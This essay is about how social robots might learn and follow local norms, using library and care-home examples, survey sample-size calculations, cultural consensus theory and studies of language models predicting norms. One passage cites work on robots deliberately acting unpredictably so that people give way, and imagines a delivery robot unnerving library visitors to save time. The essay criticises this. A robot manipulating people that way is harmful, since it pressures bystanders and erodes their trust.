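Suppose that in a library where norms are loose, some readers silence their phones, others let them ring, and nobody objects. A robot that treated every ringtone as a violation might report it to the staff or play a reminder, and either would annoy people. It would do better to expect both behaviours. Tolerating varied behaviour can also make a robot more cautious. If visitors don't reliably keep to one side of the aisle, the robot should leave more room and slow down earlier.

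A robot should probably be slow to correct people in tight countries too. In 31 of the 57 countries, participants rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response, and the link with tightness is weak. Eriksson and colleagues asked what a human witness should do, not whether a machine may reprimand anyone. Many people might object to a reprimand from a machine even if they would accept a remark from another person.

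Now suppose that two routes to a reader's table are equally acceptable, so no norm tells the robot which one to take. It could alternate at random, but people would then find it harder to anticipate. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define predictability as whether someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate the robot's motion. They distinguish it from legibility, which is whether the motion reveals the robot's goal. Their measure of predictability is the average, over the steps of a movement, of

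log (the probability that an observer would have given to that step).

Higher values are better, and 0 is perfect. This example treats the choice of route as a single step. If the robot nearly always goes left and readers expect this with 90% confidence, a left turn scores log 0.9, or about −0.11. If it picks left or right with equal probability and readers know this, every turn scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The random robot is harder to walk around, even though neither route breaks a norm.

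This matters more where rules are weak. If everyone keeps to the right, a visitor can guess what the robot will do from the local custom, but without a custom the visitor has only the robot's usual behavior to go on. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot's movements be smooth and repeatable in normal operation and become more predictable as uncertainty increases. They add that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials.

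Some experiments support this advice. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), changing how predictable a robot was significantly affected whether people accepted it and trusted its performance. It had no significant effect on their moral trust, so a designer shouldn't expect a predictable robot to also seem well-meaning. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), people acted out encounters between pedestrians and a street robot that needed help. Eight participants said that repetitive, machine-like behaviour helped them understand what the robot was trying to communicate. This evidence is only suggestive, because people played the robot.

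The reasons to let a robot vary its behavior don't depend on how loose the setting is. Participants in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) got used to the robot over several sessions, and one reflected less on the exercises because they had become predictable. The researchers recommend an understandable pattern with some variations. A companion robot could follow this advice by varying its topics of conversation but always knocking before it comes in.

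Being unpredictable can also help a robot get people to give way. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) discusses methods that do this deliberately and warns that they erode trust. A delivery robot in a library might save some time by making visitors nervous, but libraries would not want to buy a robot that did this.

Exploration is another reason. In the apple-gathering simulation, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tried replacing the fixed threshold with random sampling, where an agent draws a set of norms according to its beliefs, follows them for a while, and then draws again. This can help agents explore when they are very unsure of the norms. But a library robot that was 70% sure of a rule against chimes would follow it about 70% of the time, and asking readers about the rule would confuse them less than chimes that sounded on some days and not on others for no apparent reason.

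### What a community enforces and what a robot ought to do

So far *c* has stood for both how strongly people react to a breach and how much harm the breach does, but these can differ. A designer who sets *c* from people's reactions assumes that if a community punishes something, the robot should not do it. The robot first infers from the punishment that there is a norm, then concludes from the norm that it should comply.

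People infer norms from enforcement, and the inference is reasonable. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), participants read about a character who drops crumpled paper on the ground while another character watches. They thought a norm against littering was less likely after learning about the litter, but more likely again if the onlooker then enforced it. Enforcement is thus good evidence for *p*. A robot that learns from reactions will therefore already become more confident where people enforce norms more, so adding a national multiplier would risk counting the same evidence twice.

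The step from a norm to an obligation is harder, because communities enforce many rules that seem to have no purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should take account of these rules too. They call a rule "silly" if breaking it does nobody any direct material harm, but stress that it can matter a great deal to the people who follow it. Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI that learned to make arrows from the Awá, but kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, would break their rules.

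The researchers also used simulations to explain why silly rules might be useful. Members of a group want to know whether others will help enforce the important rules. Each interaction governed by a silly rule gives them another chance to find out, at little risk. When members wrongly came to doubt that others would enforce the rules, groups with many silly rules lost fewer people, as long as those rules placed little burden on members. When enforcement really had collapsed, members of these groups noticed sooner and left. But if showing that they would punish violations was a greater burden on members, groups with many silly rules fell apart quickly. A later study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found a related benefit among agents that learn by trial and error.

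This is a good argument for a robot to follow a harmless local custom when doing so has little downside, such as using the left-hand door because everyone else does. It is weaker as an argument that the robot's own compliance strengthens the community. In the simulations, the people tempted to break the rules aren't members of the group, and members learn about enforcement from each other's willingness to punish. The simulations also don't address what to do when a rule harms someone.

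Communities sometimes enforce rules that are harmful or that few of their members want. Gelfand and colleagues describe racist norms that spread in the American South after slavery was abolished, and an experiment in which punishing people who contributed too little led a group to overexploit its shared resource. People may also enforce an unpopular norm to prove that they follow it sincerely. In one study in Saudi Arabia, most young married men supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many other men did. A robot that learned from what these men said in public might have learned a norm that most of them privately rejected.

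That is a particular problem for using tightness to set strictness. The same review suggests that people in tight cultures may misjudge one another's values more often, because they follow norms even when they privately disagree. Scaling strictness by national tightness would then make a robot strictest in the places where enforcement is a poor guide to what people want. This is uncertain, however, because Acierno and colleagues cite forthcoming work in which people in loose cultures misjudged others more, at least about climate change.

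Enforcement can also miss real harm. A care-home resident with advanced dementia may be unable to object when a robot comes in while she is undressed. If *c* measured only reactions, it would be close to zero for her, and the robot would treat her with less respect than a resident who shouts. The findings of Molho and colleagues suggest that milder forms of this could happen wherever the person harmed has little power. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) uses the example of someone who gives to charity to look good to show that an agent can do the right thing for the wrong reasons. A robot that respects privacy only when a breach would draw complaints resembles that person, and it stops respecting privacy when a resident can't complain.

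*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes interpreting rules by what the people affected would agree to. In one of its examples, everyone affected has consented to some noise, but the police don't know this and reasonably enforce the noise ordinance. By the same reasoning, a robot could chime in a reading room if all the readers had agreed to it, and should knock at the resident's door even though she can't insist on it. But the robot usually has to guess what people would agree to, and a robot with a delivery to make, or the company that built it, may guess in its own favour.

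A supporter of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could add that outsiders are bad at judging which rules are pointless. A manufacturer that drops a local custom because it sees no use for it may offend people for reasons it doesn't understand. For chimes, doors and titles, this seems a good reason to follow the local rule and let the people who live with it decide when to change it. It is a much weaker reason in the imagined shop in Utah where staff rebuke women more readily than men for the same behaviour, because the robot would be helping to enforce a rule against customers who may never have accepted it.

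## A survey plan for one setting: do tight places need fewer respondents?

Letting a library's readers decide whether its robot may chime means interviewing them, which takes their time and a librarian's. Libraries in tight places could survey fewer people and save some of that time, but only if people there also agree more with one another.

Suppose half of a library's readers come to study and find chimes intolerable, while the other half come to meet friends and like a chime that tells them their book has arrived. The library would need to survey many readers to measure this split, even in a country with strong norms and severe punishment for breaking them.

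### Does agreement go with tightness?

*The Index of Cultural Tightness and Looseness Among 68 Countries* (Uz, 2015) measures tightness by the standard deviation of people's survey answers. Uz reasoned that people in a tight culture have similar values and behave alike, so their answers should vary less. According to Callaghan, the data were about 101,000 responses to the European and World Values Surveys from around 2000. Uz calculated one index from questions about morality, another from all the available questions, and a third that combined the two. The combined index was the most valid of the three and also did better than a measure that averages people's impressions of their own society.

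The spread of answers can mislead too, because it depends on how people use a scale. On a ten-point scale, the standard deviation is 0 if everyone in a country chooses 1, and 4.5 if half choose 1 and half choose 10. A national habit of choosing extreme answers can therefore make people look more united or more divided than they are.

Uz defines tight places as those where people's answers vary less, so they need fewer respondents almost automatically, at least for the questions in the index. But the best-known tightness scores come from the six statements about norms, and Callaghan reports a correlation of only −0.48 between scores of that kind and Uz's index. The six statements therefore account for about 23% of the variation between countries in how much answers spread. If both measures follow a bell curve, a country one standard deviation tighter than average has about a 71% chance of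 having less varied answers than the average country, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

The evidence is mixed on whether scores based on laws and religion predict how much attitudes vary. *Evaluating the Theory of Cultural Tightness-Looseness* tested two national measures, government regulation and religious conservatism, and neither was consistently associated with less varied attitudes and values. *Cross‐validation of cultural tightness and looseness measures* compared the nine US census divisions, which are groups of neighbouring states, and found a correlation of 0.92 between an index based mainly on state laws and religiosity and one based on the spread of moral values. With only nine divisions, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.66 to 0.98. This is good evidence that American regions with strict laws also have more uniform moral values, but opinions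 about noise in a library may not follow the same pattern.

### How many people to ask about one norm

Suppose a library wants to know what share of its readers accept chimes, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of respondents is

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / 0.10²,

where *s* is the share who accept chimes and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that covers 95% of a bell curve. The designer has to guess *s* in advance. The acceptance rates that Sarathy and colleagues found with their photographs show how much the guess matters:

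| Actions | Share who accepted them | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the scene, all scenes | 97% | 12 |
| Borrowed from other scenes, all scenes | 66% | 87 |
| Borrowed from other scenes, library only | 43% | 95 |

These rates come from a single study in one country, so every row would have the same national score, yet the number of respondents needed varies eightfold. Even within the library, walking, which 91% accepted, would need 32 respondents, while talking, which 42% accepted, would need 94. No norm needs more than 97, because *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when opinion is evenly split. A designer who knows nothing about a norm can therefore plan for 97 respondents in any country.

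A survey of one real setting found just as much variety. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, asked young Americans who were current or recent students about privacy in education, such as whether a professor may share a student's grade with a teaching assistant. They used expert knowledge to cut about 28,000 possible questions to 1,411, then divided these among 451 people, who each spent about 14 minutes answering 88 or 89 of them for $2. At least two-thirds of respondents gave the same yes or no answer to 29% of the questions, and 2.6% ended in an exact tie.

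Each question got 28 to 32 answers, which is too few to measure a close division. If 20 out of 30 people say no, the true share could be from 47% to 83%, so a two-thirds majority in the sample does not rule out an even split. But the method of cutting the list first would suit a library, where staff could remove questions that make no sense before surveying any readers.

Small communities need fewer interviews, regardless of their culture, because each interview covers a larger share of the population. In a care home with 40 residents, the standard correction for population size reduces the 95 respondents in the table to 29 and the 12 to 9.

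### What unanimous answers leave open

The formula is unreliable when nearly everyone agrees. If 97% of readers accept an action, there is a 69% chance that all 12 people in the sample will accept it. The formula would then give a margin of error of zero, as if the designer had asked every reader. An exact interval avoids this by including every true share that could reasonably have produced the result. It runs from 74% to 100% for 12 acceptances out of 12, and from 62% to 99.8% for 11 out of 12. Both intervals are much wider than the planned margin of 10 points allows.

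With a unanimous sample, the designer mainly needs to know how many dissenters the survey could have missed. If a share *d* of readers disagree, the chance that *n* randomly chosen readers all give the majority answer is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The largest *d* that still gives this a 5% chance is

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* for larger samples.

| Unanimous answers | Dissent they are still compatible with |
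|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 99 | 3% |

A designer who stops after five matching answers in Singapore could therefore miss disagreement among almost half of the readers. Even in the care home with 40 residents, ten unanimous answers are compatible with nine dissenters. Confirming that 97% of people agree takes 99 unanimous answers, so establishing very high agreement takes no fewer respondents than establishing an even split. A tightness score can't reduce the number needed unless the designer already trusts it to show that people agree, which is what the survey was supposed to find out.

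### When a few informants are enough

Anthropologists often describe a community's customs after talking to a dozen people or fewer. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) gave this practice a mathematical basis by introducing cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus*. They assumed that each question has one correct answer for the whole culture, that informants answer independently, and that each informant knows as much about one question as about any other.

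An informant's competence, *D*, is the probability of knowing the answer. Someone who doesn't know it guesses, so the chance of a correct answer to a yes-or-no question is *D* + (1 − *D*)/2, or (1 + *D*)/2. Two informants with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree with probability

(1 + *D*₁*D*₂)/2.

This lets the researcher estimate competence without knowing the correct answers. If two people agree on 16 of 20 questions, *D*₁*D*₂ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and if they are equally competent, each has a competence of about 0.77. With more informants, the researcher finds the competences that best fit all the pairs, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable answer to each question, giving more competent informants more weight.

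Romney and colleagues also calculated how many informants a researcher needs. The table gives their numbers for 95% confidence in each answer and the number of respondents the earlier formula requires for a 10-point margin.

| Average competence | Share expected to answer correctly | Informants to settle 90% of questions | Informants to settle 95% of questions | Respondents for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
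| 0.5 | 75% | 13 | 17 | 73 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 9 | 11 | 62 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 6 | 6 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 4 | 6 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 4 | 4 | 19 |

The theory needs far fewer people because it assumes there is a correct answer and only identifies that answer, without measuring how many people hold it. It therefore seems to support small surveys in tight places, if people there know their norms well, but only for finding the majority's answer. If 43% of readers accept talking in the library and 57% don't, the calculation treats the 43% as people who guessed wrong. A robot maker wouldn't learn that a large minority disagrees, which the robot needs for its confidence *p*.

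The weighting makes this worse because competence here means agreeing with the others, and an informant with a competence of 0.9 counts for more than two with 0.5. Care home residents from another country could score as incompetent because their customs differ, and their answers would then count for less. To partly check for this, researchers usually require one pattern of answers to be at least three times as strong as the next, since a second strong pattern suggests two groups with different norms. This check needs a list of questions, so a survey about chimes alone could not include it.

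The theory works best for facts about a setting. Half a dozen experienced librarians can probably establish where the quiet zone begins, when story time is, and whether there is an official rule about phones. But the library has to survey readers to find out how many mind a chime, because that is a matter of opinion.

### The official rule or the reader's own view

People in strict places might also give the official answer when they privately disagree with it. Everyone in a reading room can see the sign requesting silence, and a reader who likes the chime may not want to tell a librarian. The survey would then overstate agreement, and the designer would stop surveying too early. If all the readers are repeating the sign, their answers also aren't independent, and cultural consensus theory requires them to be.

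There seems to be no direct test of whether people in tight countries do this more. Acierno and colleagues cite research linking tight cultures with stronger self-monitoring, which makes it plausible that they do. Their experiment gives some indirect evidence against the idea, since people in tight countries did not move their stated views further towards a norm after reading about it. But participants answered questions about the climate online, where they had less reason to worry about what a librarian would think.

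Bunce (2020), in *Field evidence for two paths to cross-cultural competence*, warns that interview answers may reflect social pressure and that people may misjudge which norms their neighbours hold. A designer can look for these problems by asking people both what they think and how they think most of their community would answer. Bunce did this in one Indigenous Matsigenka community and two neighbouring towns in the Peruvian Amazon, with about 65 to 80 adults each. People first gave their own views privately on 14 short scenarios, such as a teacher who hits students when they don't learn and a hired man who stops work at noon to visit a friend. Later, many of the same people guessed how most of their own community had answered, and Bunce could compare the guesses with the actual answers.

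In the library, each reader could say whether they mind chimes and then guess how many of the next ten readers would. If only two in ten mind but most guess seven, the readers are probably following a rule that few of them want. This comparison would miss readers who hide their own view and expect everyone else to share the official one, so the library should also let people answer anonymously, for example on a slip of paper.

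Stronger protection requires more respondents. In one version of randomised response, each reader secretly tosses a coin, answers "I don't mind chimes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so that answer doesn't reveal what any one reader thinks. If 20% truly don't mind, 60% will give that answer, and the library can recover the 20% by doubling the excess over 50%. But the coin tosses add noise, so a margin of error of 10 points takes 369 respondents instead of 62. If people in a tight place need this much protection to answer honestly, a survey there needs more respondents than one in a loose place.

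### Combining a regional average with local answers

There is a more defensible way to use regional information. Partial pooling combines a regional average with local answers, so that local answers count for more as they accumulate. The estimate is

(*k* × regional share + number of local readers who object) / (*k* + number of local readers asked),

where *k* is the number of local answers that the regional average is worth. It depends on how much libraries in the region differ. If the average share of readers who object is *m*, and the standard deviation between libraries is *v*, then

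*k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v*² − 1.

Suppose a survey of ten libraries, with 30 readers in each, finds that on average half of readers object to chimes. The ten results have a standard deviation of 17.5 points, but chance alone would produce about 9. Removing the chance variation leaves a standard deviation of about 15 points (√(17.5² − 9²)) for the real differences between libraries. This gives *k* = 0.25/0.0225 − 1, or about 10, so the regional average counts as much as about 10 local answers. If the standard deviation of the real differences were only 5 points, the regional average would count as much as 99 local answers, and a library could almost skip its own survey.

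We can use the same formula to estimate how many interviews a tightness score would save. A score that correlates at *r* with the share of objectors multiplies the unexplained variance between libraries by (1 − *r*²). *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* reports a correlation of 0.10 between countries' tightness and their disapproval of everyday behaviour, while the 33-nation study found 0.55 between two similar measures. If the score predicted objections to chimes equally well, *k* would rise from 10.1 to 10.2 with the lower correlation and to 14.9 with the higher one, saving the library between about 0.1 and 5 interviews. These are probably overestimates, because both correlations are between whole countries and the score has to predict objections to a single act in a single building.

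A designer without a regional survey of chimes could start from ratings of similar acts. Eriksson and colleagues also tested their model of moral concerns on 19 contentious behaviours in 42 societies, where it predicted 76% of the variance in moral norms. A chime is not a contentious moral issue, but predicting each behaviour separately is closer to what a library needs than using one score for all behaviours.

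### When to stop asking

The library only has to choose between a chime and silence, so the survey only needs to show whether the share of readers who object is above or below the 25% threshold from the opening example. For simplicity, we can treat that share as the probability that a rule applies, as though the robot were about to disturb one reader chosen at random. The survey can stop once the library is 95% sure which side of 25% the share is on.

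Suppose the regional average is 50%, *k* is 10, and only one in ten readers at this library objects. The designer begins as if ten readers had already answered and five had objected. The neutral alternative gives equal weight to every possible share of objectors from 0 to 100%.

| Local readers asked | Number who object | Pooled estimate | Sure that under 25% object, with regional average | Sure that under 25% object, with neutral start |
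|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 20 | 2 | 23% | 61% | 93% |
| 40 | 4 | 18% | 90% | 99% |
| 60 | 6 | 16% | 97% | over 99% |

Starting from the misleading regional average adds 20 interviews at this library. At a library closer to the average, it would save some. For example, if 7 of the first 20 readers there object, a designer who started from the regional average can be 96% sure that more than a quarter of all readers object, and can stop. With the neutral start, the designer would be only 87% sure and would have to interview more.

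The first row shows why the library needs a minimum number of local answers. Before anyone has answered, the designer is already 95% sure, from the regional average alone, that more than a quarter of readers object to chimes. A robot that stopped asking then would stay silent even in a library where 90% of readers don't mind chimes, and nobody would discover the mistake.

A reasonable rule would be to survey readers in batches of 20 and stop when the pooled estimate gives 95% certainty either way. Checking after every answer would create more chances to stop because of a chance run of similar answers. If the result is still unclear after 100 readers, the true share is probably close to 25%, so either choice will do about equally well on average. The library could then let staff decide or allow chimes only at certain hours.

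The rule works only if the readers are a fair sample. Friends at one table may think alike, and if answers within groups of five have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, 100 answers are only as informative as 45 independent ones. It is better to ask one person per table, on different days and in different rooms, and to analyse the children's room separately. In a care home, the survey also needs a way to include residents who can't easily answer, since the robot may disturb them most.

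### Can a language model answer for the readers?

Asking a language model costs almost nothing, and early results look impressive. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) took 555 Americans' ratings of 555 everyday scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9, and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 98% of participants.

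But a survey averages several people's ratings, and that average is much more accurate than one person's rating. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the typical standard error of the average was 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average of six people's ratings would typically be off by about 0.66 points. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 on average, and the other three models by 0.76 to 0.87. On this rough calculation, a model's estimate is about as accurate as the average rating of three to six randomly chosen respondents.

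Asking more models adds little, because they make similar mistakes. Their errors had correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, averaging about 0.49. If four models are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.49, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, whereas four independent sources would halve it. All four models underestimated the acceptability of mumbling at the movies by 2 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the generally negative sense of "mumbling" and missed that it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. A model could make the same kind of mistake about a robot's chime, which may be less disturbing than speech.

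*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* compared six models with 320 people who estimated American norms for the same 555 scenarios. The models were clearly better than the average person, but combining several models hardly helped, while combining people's estimates helped a great deal. Errors differ more between people than between models, so people's errors largely cancel out when their estimates are combined. Combinations of models and people were substantially better than either alone, which suggests adding a model's estimate to the survey instead of replacing the respondents.

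Models are less useful outside the United States. Eriksson and colleagues found that their four models made societies look too similar. Asking the models in local languages raised the average correlation with the survey's national differences by only 0.04 to 0.12. No model recovered the differences between how people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, whether the model was asked in English or Arabic. The models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, so a robot that relied on them would tend to be too strict.

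In the same data, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were somewhat better at predicting how a society differs from the world average if its people saw it as tight. The relationship was not significant for the other two models, and it was no longer significant for any of the four once the researchers took world region into account.

A model is also a poor source for how much people disagree, the number a survey plan depends on most. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested models' predictions of how people react to breaches of norms, and every model gave less varied answers than humans did. If a designer asked one model about chimes 60 times and got 60 identical answers, they would show only that the model is consistent. The designer could not use the earlier table to limit dissent to 5%, because the answers all come from one source. Newer models may estimate the average better, and a designer could reasonably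 count such an estimate as a few imaginary readers in the pooled formula, but the library would still have to ask its first 20 real readers.
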